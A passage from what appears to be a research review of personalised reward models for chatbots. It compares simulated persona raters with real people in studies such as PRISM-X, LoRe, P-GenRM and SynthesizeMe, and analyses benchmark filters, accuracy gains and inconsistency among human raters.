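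Descriptions that real people wrote about themselves should be a better basis for personas. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* used the profiles of PRISM's 1,500 participants, which include their age, education and religion, their values in their own words, and how they want a language model to behave.

The paper's method treats each user's reward as a weighted sum of a few base reward functions, which it learns from the data. It needs many users to judge the same pair of answers, but PRISM's participants each judged answers to their own prompts. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o judge each pair in the role of each of 50 randomly chosen participants, which produced about 110,000 labels on 2,262 prompts.

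Several steps in the procedure increase disagreement. The researchers kept only prompts that they considered inherently controversial. One answer in each pair came from PRISM, and the other was that answer revised to suit a randomly chosen participant. The researchers also told GPT-4o to focus only on which answer was better for the user, not on which was better in general. Real people presumably care about both, so these simulated users probably disagree more than the participants would have. The disagreement filter in UltraFeedback-P has a similar effect.

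With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the method predicted the simulated choices 10% to 15% better than a pooled model, on a standard measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected answers. Using more than about six base functions brought little improvement. GPT-4o made all the choices, so these functions may only describe how it turns a profile into a preference, not how people's tastes vary.

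The researchers also tried their method on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. The base functions came from the 84 role-played users described earlier, whose personas were pairs of traits such as "formal" and "concise". The method learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices, between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised revision of it. Volunteers chose the revision 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

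So what the method learned from simulated users helped somewhat with real ones. We can't tell how much of the 67% came from knowing the individual, though, because the experiment had no revisions aimed at the average volunteer. Some changes may have been improvements almost anyone would like.

### Whether personas choose too much alike

*PersonalLLM* criticises persona raters for the opposite fault, agreeing too much. The study took 500 personas from a public collection and prompted a reward model to score eight answers to each question as each persona would. It compared the results with 1,000 of its own simulated users, each of whom gives different weights to the scores of ten reward models.

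For close to 90% of the prompts, more than half of the personas had the same favourite answer. Among the reward-model users, this happened for only about half of the prompts. At least five of the eight answers were somebody's favourite for roughly 30% of prompts with personas and 60% with reward-model users, but there were twice as many reward-model users, so unusual choices were more likely to appear.

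*PersonalLLM* concludes that personas have homogeneous preferences "relative to humans", but no people judged these answers. The experiment compares two simulations and doesn't show which has a realistic amount of disagreement. The persona may also have had little effect on the scores, because they came from a reward model trained to score general quality. A chatbot told to set general quality aside might have produced more varied choices.

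The authors did compare their reward-model users with people on a different task, answering multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. On a scale where 1 means the simulated and real answers have the same distribution, their users scored 0.839, higher than any language model in an earlier study. They didn't report a score for the 500 personas, so this comparison doesn't show whether personas are more uniform than people either.

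### What people preferred in PRISM-X

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants try chatbots trained on the preferences they had expressed. These 530 people came from 52 countries and returned in September 2025, about two years after the original study.

Each participant compared four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences. The third was fine-tuned similarly but also learned a short set of numbers for each participant, which it processed along with that person's prompts. The fourth received a written description of the participant, based either on demographics alone or on demographics and a summary of the person's past choices. For some participants, the fourth chatbot used a larger Llama model.

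Participants had four kinds of conversation: on any topic, on their values, on something controversial and on their emotional wellbeing. For each kind, they typed one prompt, saw an answer from each of four chatbots and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four chatbots for at least two minutes before ranking them and rating each from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Chosen first from the opening answers | Rating relative to the unmodified model | Same, adjusted for length |
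|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 |
| Unmodified model | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 |

Pooled and personalised fine-tuning both clearly helped, and about three quarters of the improvement in ratings came without any information about the user. Personalisation added 1.46 points out of 100, a statistically significant but small gain. In the opening choices, the personalised chatbot's lead over the pooled one narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. In the final rankings, participants placed the personalised chatbot above the pooled one 51% of the time.

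Length explains part of these results. The fine-tuned chatbots' opening answers averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length reduces the gap in ratings between personalised and pooled fine-tuning to about 0.7 points. It also removes the gap in the final rankings, where both chatbots have 1.19 times the unmodified model's odds of coming first. The gap in opening choices stays about the same size.

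Kirk and colleagues argue that the personalised chatbot's remaining lead over the unmodified model suggests a benefit from tailoring beyond longer answers. But pooled fine-tuning also keeps most of its lead in the ratings, so comparing the personalised chatbot with the unmodified model can't isolate the effect of tailoring. A cleaner test, which the study didn't include, would give some participants a chatbot with another person's numbers.

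The gain may be small because people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. The original study collected about 45 ratings per person, which may also be too few to learn how individual preferences differ. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled chatbot may personalise indirectly. If people who ask about a particular topic tend to share tastes, the prompt gives the chatbot information about the user's tastes.

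Participants' tastes may also have changed, but their stated preferences were fairly stable. Kirk and colleagues showed each participant their own 2023 description of an ideal chatbot, and 92% agreed that it still represented their views. When invited to edit it, 47% made changes, usually small ones. This is some evidence that people differ in lasting ways, though people may be inclined to agree with their own words. Stated preferences were also only weakly related to the choices people made in the original PRISM study.

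None of this is evidence for or against hidden types. The personalised chatbot represents each user as a blend of shared components, and such blends could fit either distinct groups or a continuum.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The model received the person's demographic details, their description of their values and their instructions for how a chatbot should behave. After excluding conversations with technical errors, they could compare GPT-4o's rankings with 1,855 rankings by 497 people.

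They ran the simulation in two main ways. In the judgement condition, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the chatbots. In the dynamic condition, it received only the general instructions for the setting, such as to discuss something controversial, and held its own conversations with the four chatbots before ranking them. The dynamic condition is closer to how researchers would use a simulator in place of people, because they would have no human conversations to show it.

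To compare two rankings, Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's tau. Four chatbots form six pairs. If $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for random ones. If a participant ranks the chatbots A, B, C, D and GPT-4o ranks them B, A, C, D, they disagree on one of the six pairs and tau is 0.67.

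To set a human standard, Kirk and colleagues converted each participant's 0-to-100 ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly. The shares of pairs in the table below are calculated from tau.

| Source of the ranking compared with the participant's own | Average tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
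| GPT-4o, judgement condition | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, dynamic condition | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The human standard of 0.57 comes from people judging the same conversations twice within minutes. They might agree with themselves less after a month, so this standard may be too demanding for predicting their lasting tastes.

The dynamic condition also makes agreement harder, because GPT-4o and the participant ranked different conversations. A participant who held four new conversations might change their ranking too, and the study didn't measure by how much. Tau remained at about 0.1 even when GPT-4o was given the participant's real opening prompt.

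Even so, giving every participant the population's overall ranking, with personalised fine-tuning first and the written description last, would predict individual choices about as well. Based on the win rates that Kirk and colleagues estimated for each pair of chatbots, this would produce an average tau of about 0.18 and name the right favourite about 31% of the time. GPT-4o did only slightly better when it read the real conversations, and its tau was lower when it held its own conversations. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, which didn't know the overall ranking or which chatbot was which, but it shows how little the profiles contributed to predicting individual choices.

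### Right on average, wrong about individuals

GPT-4o did much better at predicting the overall results. Kirk and colleagues used the Plackett–Luce model to estimate each chatbot's probability of coming first, separately for the human and simulated rankings. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 in the judgement condition and 0.98 in the dynamic condition.

A simulator can get the averages right without any information about individuals. If 60% of people prefer one chatbot to another, a simulator that assigns this preference to a random 60% of them reproduces the average exactly, but its predictions for individuals are correct only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time.

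Something similar probably happened here. GPT-4o favoured long, specific and flattering conversations about as strongly as people did, and conversations with the fine-tuned chatbots had more of all three qualities. These general tastes could have led GPT-4o to roughly the right overall ranking.

It also strongly favoured whichever chatbot came first in its input. In the dynamic condition it ranked the first one best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. In the judgement condition the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%, while people ranked the chatbot in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so the bias cancels out in the averages, but it still distorts individual rankings. The reward-factorization study reduced this bias by showing GPT-4o each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

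The high correlations were also calculated from only four chatbots, two of which did clearly better than the others. From the human rankings, the estimated probabilities of coming first were 0.31 for personalised fine-tuning, 0.30 for pooled fine-tuning, 0.22 for the unmodified model and 0.17 for the written description. The simulation's typical error was 0.010 to 0.012, about as large as the difference between personalised and pooled fine-tuning. In the judgement condition, GPT-4o ranked these two in the wrong order.

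A simulation like this one can therefore show that fine-tuning helps, but it can't reliably show whether personalisation helps further. It also can't show who prefers what. Clusters among GPT-4o's simulated participants would give us little reason to expect the same groups among the real participants.

### Different conversations

The simulated participants also raised different topics from the people they imitated. GPT-4o tended to raise familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to Britain, or news from after GPT-4o's training. Kirk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's safety training discourages it from starting conversations on politically sensitive subjects.

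To measure variety, they converted each message into a vector and calculated the distances between different users' messages. Human users' messages were much further apart than simulated users' messages in every setting, and the two distributions of distances barely overlapped. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied the most and the simulated ones remained very similar. This is more direct evidence than *PersonalLLM* offers that personas are too uniform, although it concerns what simulated users talk about and not which answers they prefer.

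The simulated messages also differed in style. An automated grader gave human messages an average of 7.3 for naturalness and simulated ones 2.3, on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4o agreed with the chatbots and praised them far more than people did, and it often repeated details from its profile word for word.

These habits changed how the chatbots behaved. In human conversations, flattery from either side tended to increase flattery from the other, but in simulated ones, a more flattering message from the user led to a less flattering reply. The chatbots were also more opinionated and specific with simulated users than with people. A researcher who tested them only in simulation would therefore be judging behaviour that real users might not see.

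### Language models as judges of personalised answers

Castricato and colleagues assumed that a persona always prefers the answer rewritten for it. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, give reason to doubt this. They extracted facts and preferences from real users' WildChat conversations. Five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then each wrote two answers to a new prompt, one generic and one tailored to the details that human annotators had judged relevant.

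Three annotators rated each pair from 1 (strong preference for the generic answer) to 5 (strong preference for the tailored one). They judged 54.6% of the tailored answers to be no better than the generic ones, a figure that includes ties. This result is much less favorable to tailoring than the one in *PERSONA*, where GPT-4 preferred the rewritten answers 96% of the time, though the prompts and models differ.

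The same five language models also acted as judges, and all of them gave higher ratings on average than the people did. The average human rating was 3.18, barely above neutral, while the models' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. Some of the open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a personal detail, with phrases such as "given your interest in machine learning". The human annotators' ratings hardly differed between answers with and without such mentions.

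The models' ratings correlated with the average human rating at between 0.11 and 0.38, while the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33. At that level of agreement, we would expect a fourth annotator's ratings to correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best models therefore came fairly close to a person at judging which answers benefited more from tailoring, though their inflated scores were a clearer failure.

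An earlier stage of the study suggests where the inflation might come from. Zhang and colleagues asked people and models whether each detail about a user should affect the answer to a given prompt. People said yes for about 20% of the details, and models for 40% to 60%. The models also agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.60) much more than they agreed with people (0.30), so a researcher couldn't detect the problem by checking one model against another.

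Persona raters may make the same mistake and let too much of a profile influence their choices, which would exaggerate the differences between people with different profiles, even if the personas were too uniform in other respects. But the annotators were judging what would suit somebody else, as in *PERSONA*. Only *PRISM-X* compares simulated choices with the choices of the people being simulated.

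### Better simulators

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues describe their way of prompting it as widely used but relatively naive. Newer methods train simulators on records of human behaviour rather than relying on a description. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes that simulations match human data more closely as models have become better at reasoning and able to process longer inputs. The results of *PRISM-X* may therefore understate what current simulators can do.

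*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), a study of simulated participants in design research, found that detailed personas did not systematically improve the simulated preferences. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) tested whether language models could predict where people would click first in user-experience tests. In 96% of the tasks, simulating participants one at a time matched the human results less closely than asking the model to answer for a whole population at once. Personalised reward models need users simulated individually, because they have to learn which choices belong to the same person.

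## What personalised reward models gain on labels from real people

Several research groups have trained personalised reward models on real people's choices. On PRISM, their results range from several percentage points worse than a pooled model to ten points better. The best results suggest that a few of someone's past choices can help predict their next one, but none of these studies tests whether people fall into types.

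### Datasets that record who chose

Personalisation needs labels linked to the people who gave them. Kirk and colleagues collected such labels for PRISM in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant typed a prompt, read up to four answers from different language models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100. The model with the highest rating then continued the conversation, and the participant rated two answers in each later turn.

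Researchers turn these ratings into preference pairs by comparing answers to the same message. Four ratings make six pairs, but the pairs contain no more information than the ratings, so the number of pairs overstates how much can be learned about a person. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating with a slider takes more mental effort than making a simple choice and adds noise to each person's ratings.

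Visitors to Chatbot Arena write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. One release of the data contains 33,000 conversations from 13,383 visitors. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) say in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that many visitors came to test the models instead of asking for help.

Two other datasets have more labels per person. In Reddit TL;DR, workers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the 40 workers who labelled at least 50 pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced the other dataset, Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

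| Dataset | People | Labels per person | Did several people judge the same answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 13,383 | 2.5 on average | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Median of 19 rated turns | No |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Median of 67 choices | Yes, at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts |
| Reddit TL;DR, workers with 50 or more labels | 40 | About 4,000 on average | Yes, for some posts |

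In the earlier example, telling two types from an even spread of tastes required four labels per person, but Arena averages only 2.5. PRISM has more labels per person, but no two participants judged the same answers, so researchers can't observe their disagreements directly.

PRISM's answers may also be too similar to reveal what people want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* kept PRISM's prompts and answers but had GPT-4o relabel them to favour particular values, such as traditional and religious ones over secular ones. Training on these labels hardly changed the language models' behaviour, because the answers varied too little in the values they expressed. The researchers then had one model write four deliberately varied answers to each prompt. Models fine-tuned on these answers expressed the chosen values better than their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

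A personalised model might therefore gain little on PRISM even if the participants had strongly opposed values. Community Alignment uses deliberately varied answers for this reason. The variety probably increases the share of pairs on which people disagree, so a gain on this dataset could overstate the gain on a chatbot's ordinary answers.

### The filters in PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from Chatbot Arena and PRISM to compare personalised reward models on human labels. They used three filters. The first keeps only people with at least five preference pairs. The second uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether reasonable people could disagree about which answer is better, which rules out requests such as sorting a list of numbers. Its judgements matched the researchers' on 83% of test examples. The third uses five language models to predict which answer the person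 chose, and drops the pairs on which all five make the same prediction.

| Stage | Arena pairs (people) | PRISM pairs (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| At least five pairs per person | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Prompt judged personalisable | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Model judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (about 720) |

The starting figure for PRISM equals the number of individual ratings in the dataset, so it may not be a count of pairs. After filtering, the median person has 7 pairs in the Arena part and 22 in the PRISM part. The earliest 70% of each person's pairs provide context and the rest test the model, so a typical Arena user has about five context pairs and two test pairs.

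As with UF-P-2, a gain on the benchmark is measured only on the pairs that pass the filters. On Arena, the second and third filters keep 13% of the pairs from people with enough data. If personalisation made no difference on the other 87%, a five-point gain on the benchmark would be a gain of about 0.7 points across all of these people's pairs.

Unlike the disagreement filter in UltraFeedback-P, the third filter selects pairs on which models, rather than people, disagree. Some of these pairs may also divide people, while others may contain two answers of such similar quality that a person's choice is close to random. A pooled model isn't limited to 50% accuracy here, because the data don't contain an opposite label for every pair.

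The filter also makes ordinary language models look worse as judges, because it removes the pairs that are easiest for them. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five models used for filtering, correctly predicts only 56.7% of the remaining Arena choices when given no information about the person. A large improvement over such a judge is therefore weaker evidence than a small improvement over a pooled reward model trained on human choices.

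(A benchmark with a very similar name, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, contains answers that a language model wrote to follow or violate a user's criteria, so its labels aren't people's choices.)

### Accuracy on held-out choices

Four methods show the range of results on human labels.

SynthesizeMe, from Ryan and colleagues, uses a language model to generate possible reasons for each of a person's past choices. It keeps the reasons that led to correct predictions, turns them into a short persona, and adds the persona and a few informative past choices to the prompt of a judge or reward model. PLUS, described earlier, also summarises the person in words.

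P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that writes out its reasoning before it scores an answer. The model describes what the person seems to want in the current situation, draws up weighted criteria and marks each answer against them. It can also average the scores from several runs of this process and include scores based on the histories of similar people.

Like the reward-factorization method described earlier, LoRe builds each person's reward from $B$ shared basic functions, $R_1, \dots, R_B$. For person $i$, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a weighted average:

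$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{ik}\,R_k(x,y), \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{B} w_{ik} = 1$$

For a new person, LoRe keeps the basic functions fixed and learns only the weights.

The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out human choices. "New" people are those whose choices were not used to train the shared model, though the personalised models receive some of their past choices as context. The SynthesizeMe and P-GenRM figures are for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

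| Method and test data | Pooled | Personalised | Difference | Meaning of ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe, Arena, new people | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 69.7 ± 5.3 | +1.4 | 95% interval |
| SynthesizeMe, PRISM, new people | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 62.7 ± 1.7 | −1.6 | 95% interval |
| PLUS, PRISM, known people | 59.8 | 62.9 | +3.1 | Not reported |
| PLUS, PRISM, new people | 62.9 | 59.7 | −3.2 | Not reported |
| P-GenRM, Arena, new people | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 72.7 ± 1.9 | +5.5 | Standard error, 5 runs |
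| P-GenRM, PRISM, new people | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 65.3 ± 0.6 | +2.1 | Standard error, 5 runs |
| P-GenRM with repeated scoring, Arena | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 75.9 ± 1.7 | +8.7 | Standard error, 5 runs |
| P-GenRM with repeated scoring, PRISM | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 68.1 ± 0.7 | +4.8 | Standard error, 5 runs |
| LoRe, PRISM, known people | 64.0 ± 1.0 | 71.0 ± 0.9 | +7.0 | Standard deviation, 20 splits |
| LoRe, PRISM, new people | 61.0 ± 1.2 | 71.0 ± 1.0 | +10.0 | Standard deviation, 20 splits |

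SynthesizeMe does not clearly improve a pooled reward model. Ryan and colleagues report Arena accuracies for their reward models that are all consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, so the 1.4-point gain amounts to four more correct predictions. With the 70-billion-parameter model, SynthesizeMe added two correct predictions on Arena and slightly lowered accuracy on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues note that the improvements fall within the confidence intervals, and they mainly recommend SynthesizeMe for language models that act as judges without fine-tuning.

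VPL led the pooled model by 25 points on UF-P-2 but scored well below it on both parts of PersonalRewardBench. The PersonalRewardBench comparison is unfair to VPL because the pooled model trained on the unfiltered data, which includes about 23,000 Arena entries. VPL needs a context set for each person and apparently trained on the filtered data, which includes only 23 training users from Arena. VPL also trailed the pooled model for new PRISM participants in two other studies, by 2.8 points in Bose et al. and 3.8 points in Nam et al.

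P-GenRM's results are more encouraging. If Zhang and colleagues used the same 284 Arena pairs, its basic version predicted about 15 more of them correctly than the pooled model did. A gain that small could be partly due to luck, and the standard errors cover variation between runs but not the choice of test users. The width of Ryan and colleagues' intervals suggests that the PRISM test is about ten times as large, so P-GenRM's gains there are more reliable, especially with repeated scoring.

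LoRe's ten-point gain for new people is the largest. It comes from fewer than four labelled pairs per person and is many times larger than the variation between random splits. People in the data had about seven conversations each, and Bose and colleagues trained on half of each person's data. This suggests about one pair per conversation, so LoRe was probably predicting choices in conversations it hadn't learned from.

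A better language model doesn't explain LoRe's gain either, because LoRe and the pooled model both start from the same fixed list of 4,096 numbers for each answer. Each reward function is a weighted sum of those numbers. Averaging several such functions gives another weighted sum, so LoRe's model of any one person is no more complex than the pooled model.

LoRe learns a new person's weights from that person's labels alone, so it may be learning what most people like as well as how this person differs. Bose and colleagues found that accuracy for new people rose steadily with more labels, which could reflect either kind of learning. Researchers could separate the two by also measuring accuracy when new people are given the average weights of the people in the training data, or the weights of someone chosen at random.

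### The same methods on simulated and human labels

Nam et al. and Bose et al. each tested their method on both kinds of label. The pooled models' accuracy varies widely across these datasets, so the last column gives the share of their errors that personalisation removed.

| Method and labels | Pooled | Personalised | Difference | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUS, simulated, UF-P-2 | 58.1 | 69.4 | +11.3 | 27% |
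| PLUS, simulated, UF-P-4 | 53.5 | 62.1 | +8.6 | 18% |
| PLUS, human, PRISM, known people | 59.8 | 62.9 | +3.1 | 8% |
| PLUS, human, PRISM, new people | 62.9 | 59.7 | −3.2 | −9% |
| LoRe, simulated, PersonalLLM with $\alpha = 0.001$ | 86.4 | 93.8 | +7.4 | 54% |
| LoRe, simulated, PersonalLLM with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 93.2 | 96.0 | +2.8 | 41% |
| LoRe, human, PRISM | 62.5 | 71.0 | +8.5 | 23% |
| LoRe, human, TL;DR, 100 pairs per training worker | 60.0 | 65.6 | +5.6 | 14% |
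| LoRe, human, TL;DR, 150 pairs per training worker | 63.7 | 66.5 | +2.8 | 8% |

PLUS clearly does worse on PRISM than on UltraFeedback. LoRe gains more percentage points on PRISM than on any of the simulated populations, but it removes a much larger share of the errors on simulated labels. That larger share would be likely even if real people differed from each other as much as simulated users do, because people's choices are partly inconsistent and no model can predict the inconsistent part.

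On TL;DR, LoRe's lead halves when the training data grow from 100 to 150 pairs per worker, mostly because the pooled model improves by 3.7 points. Some of LoRe's lead may therefore come from learning more efficiently from limited data. An experiment with several thousand pairs per worker would show whether the lead keeps shrinking.

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets, two of them simulated. In P-SOUPS, the simulated users have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. In the paper's version of PersonalLLM, eight reward models act as the users. Only TL;DR contains human labels, and Dong and colleagues use those from the five workers who labelled the most pairs.

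In one comparison of reward models, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagreed. In the P-SOUPS dataset, at least one user dissents from the majority on every pair, and at least 30% of users dissent on 98% of pairs. In the TL;DR dataset, at least one worker dissents on 49% of pairs, and at least 30% of workers dissent on 27%. All but one of the methods performed about equally well on TL;DR, including a pooled model and a method that trains a separate model for each person. The exception, which looked up similar past examples, did worse.

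Dong and colleagues explain the contrast by the "room for personalization", the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of each person's choices. On TL;DR, the majority's choice matches each worker's choice 81% to 87% of the time. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would therefore miss 13% to 19% of each worker's choices, and some of those misses may occur because workers choose inconsistently. The five workers may also be unusually alike, so this result doesn't rule out larger gains in a more varied population.

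Fine-tuning a general reward model for individual users in the simulated datasets also lowered its scores on tests of safety and reasoning, by up to 20% in Dong and colleagues' experiments. The scores stayed largely stable on TL;DR, where there was less to personalise.

### Where the gains come from

Most of the improvement on Arena comes from learning what people in general prefer. Without any information about the person, Llama 3.1 8B correctly predicts 53.7% of choices as a judge and 68.3% after Ryan and colleagues fine-tune it as a pooled reward model. Adding the persona and past choices raises accuracy by only another 1.4 points. PRISM-X found a similar split between the gains from general and individual preferences.

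A method can also beat the basic pooled model while using no information about the person. Nam and colleagues tested Siththaranjan and colleagues' detector of hidden context on PRISM, where it scored 61.8% for known people and 65.3% for new ones, at least two points above the basic pooled model in both cases. Its gain for known people was about two thirds of PLUS's, and it scored much higher than PLUS for new ones. Adding a person's past conversations to the reward model's input, with no summary, gained 0.3 points for known people and lost 2.3 for new ones, so extra text alone doesn't seem to help.

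Nam and colleagues also gave PLUS summaries to OpenAI's models and asked them to predict the choices of 308 new PRISM participants. The summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1, a stronger model, scored 74.35% with or without them. The summaries may therefore mainly have given GPT-4o information that is true of most people. The examples that Nam and colleagues print include preferences for detailed, balanced and factual answers, which many people share. In another test, answers that GPT-4o tailored to the summaries won 72% of comparisons with its default answers, but a reward model picked the winners, and it predicts only about 62% of people's choices on PRISM.

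SynthesizeMe's personas have the same weakness. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched what the person had said they wanted from a language model. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 56.1% of personas matched the right person, but 46% to 47% matched a person picked at random.

Demographic information helps only a little. In a preliminary experiment on a sample of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to predict people's choices. Its accuracy was 62.4% with no information about the person and 63.3% with details such as age, education and religion. The person's own instructions for how an AI should behave raised it to 64.2%. Combining those instructions with the person's ratings of various qualities and a persona inferred by o3 raised it to 66.2%. On PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues found past choices more useful than demographics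 for their two larger Llama models, but less useful for the smallest.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives the clearest sign that individual histories matter. They had P-GenRM score each answer eight times using the person's own history, then eight times using only the histories of similar people. Accuracy fell from 73.6% to 66.9% on Arena and from 65.8% to 57.7% on PRISM. The language model, its training and the number of scores were the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the drop. The drop may still exaggerate the value of personal information, because P-GenRM learned to rely on the history it receives, and someone else's history can mislead it.

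We also can't attribute P-GenRM's whole lead over the pooled model to personal information. Before reinforcement learning, P-GenRM already had people's histories but scored only 66.8% on Arena and 57.1% on PRISM, below the pooled model on both. The later training stages, which reward correct predictions, added six to eight points. They may have improved P-GenRM's use of a person's history, but also its judgement of answers in general. Zhang and colleagues didn't report a version trained the same way without histories, which would help separate these effects.

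### Individual differences and types

None of these studies compares a model of discrete types with a model of continuous variation. LoRe gives each person a set of continuous weights, and Bose and colleagues present this as a way to avoid rigid categories. SynthesizeMe and PLUS describe each person in words. Dong and colleagues measure how often people disagree, but do not test whether the disagreements form groups.

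P-GenRM comes closest to using types, because it sorts its descriptions of people's preferences into 50 clusters, which Zhang and colleagues call prototypes. They use k-means, an algorithm that divides any data into as many clusters as the researcher requests. They chose 50 because more clusters captured little extra variation and didn't improve accuracy. A continuum of preferences could produce the same pattern, since at some point the clusters would contain too few people to be useful. Their plot shows people gathered around the prototypes, but they didn't compare it with a plot of simulated people whose tastes vary continuously.

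Ryan and colleagues also had a language model group the Arena personas by theme, and it found 13 clusters, such as "Analytical Depth" and "Humor and Playfulness". The clusters have 581 members in total, but the benchmark has only 131 Arena users. Most people seem to belong to several clusters, so the clusters are more like overlapping interests than types.

The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* offers more direct evidence about how tastes are distributed. Each participant saw 20 prompts, with answers that expressed opposite values or a balance between them. The researchers scored participants on two dimensions, secular against traditional values and self-expression against survival, by averaging the values in the answers each person chose. In each of the five countries, the scores had a single peak near the balanced position.

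This is evidence against large, widely separated groups on these two dimensions, but it doesn't rule out groups that are closer together. About 70% of the prompts concerned these dimensions, so each score is probably based on seven choices at most. Suppose that half the population picks the secular answer 80% of the time and the other half picks it 20% of the time. With seven choices each, their average scores would form two clear peaks. If the two groups instead picked it 65% and 35% of the time, chance variation would merge the peaks into one.

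## Other causes of disagreement among real raters

Attribute raters never contradict themselves and differ only in what they value. Real people's labels can also differ because of carelessness, scoring habits, misunderstandings or the topics they ask about. Some of these causes can be mistaken for hidden types, and some let a personalised model predict labels better without learning anything about values.

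### Inconsistent answers

People often answer survey questions they have no opinion about. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this finding to preference data. They distinguish non-attitudes, which are answers with no preference behind them, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A constructed preference is real at the time but may change with the wording or the occasion.

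They searched PRISM for cases where one person rated similar content more than once. They report 683 such pairs of ratings. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and in 44 of those 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. One person said "Hello" three times, received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

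Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they saw no plausible basis for a preference about a greeting or a plain factual answer. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. These classifications are interpretations of the content, since nobody asked the raters to explain their scores. The paper doesn't report how many identical answers received similar scores, so we can't calculate how often people contradict themselves in such cases.

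Another probably misleading figure is that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. The paper's robustness checks show nearly the same rate for about 44,000 pairs, apparently matched by prompt alone. PRISM has 8,011 opening prompts with up to four answers each, which would make up to 48,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt, so many of the 44,000 may be pairs of this kind. Giving different answers different scores isn't inconsistent. Even when a participant scored the same answer differently, their preference may not have changed, because participants rated answers side by side, and a greeting might score lower next to a better one.

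Random inconsistency can't make a personalised model more accurate, because no model can predict it. It can produce an apparent type, though, if some raters are more inconsistent than others. Liu and colleagues describe a common model that gives each rater $i$ a "rationality" parameter $\beta_i$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

With a reward gap of 2, a rater with $\beta_i = 1$ picks A 88% of the time and a rater with $\beta_i = 0.25$ picks it 62% of the time. A model with two types could assign these raters to different types, although they agree that A is better. Knowing $\beta_i$ improves the predicted probabilities but never changes the predicted choice, so accuracy stays the same.

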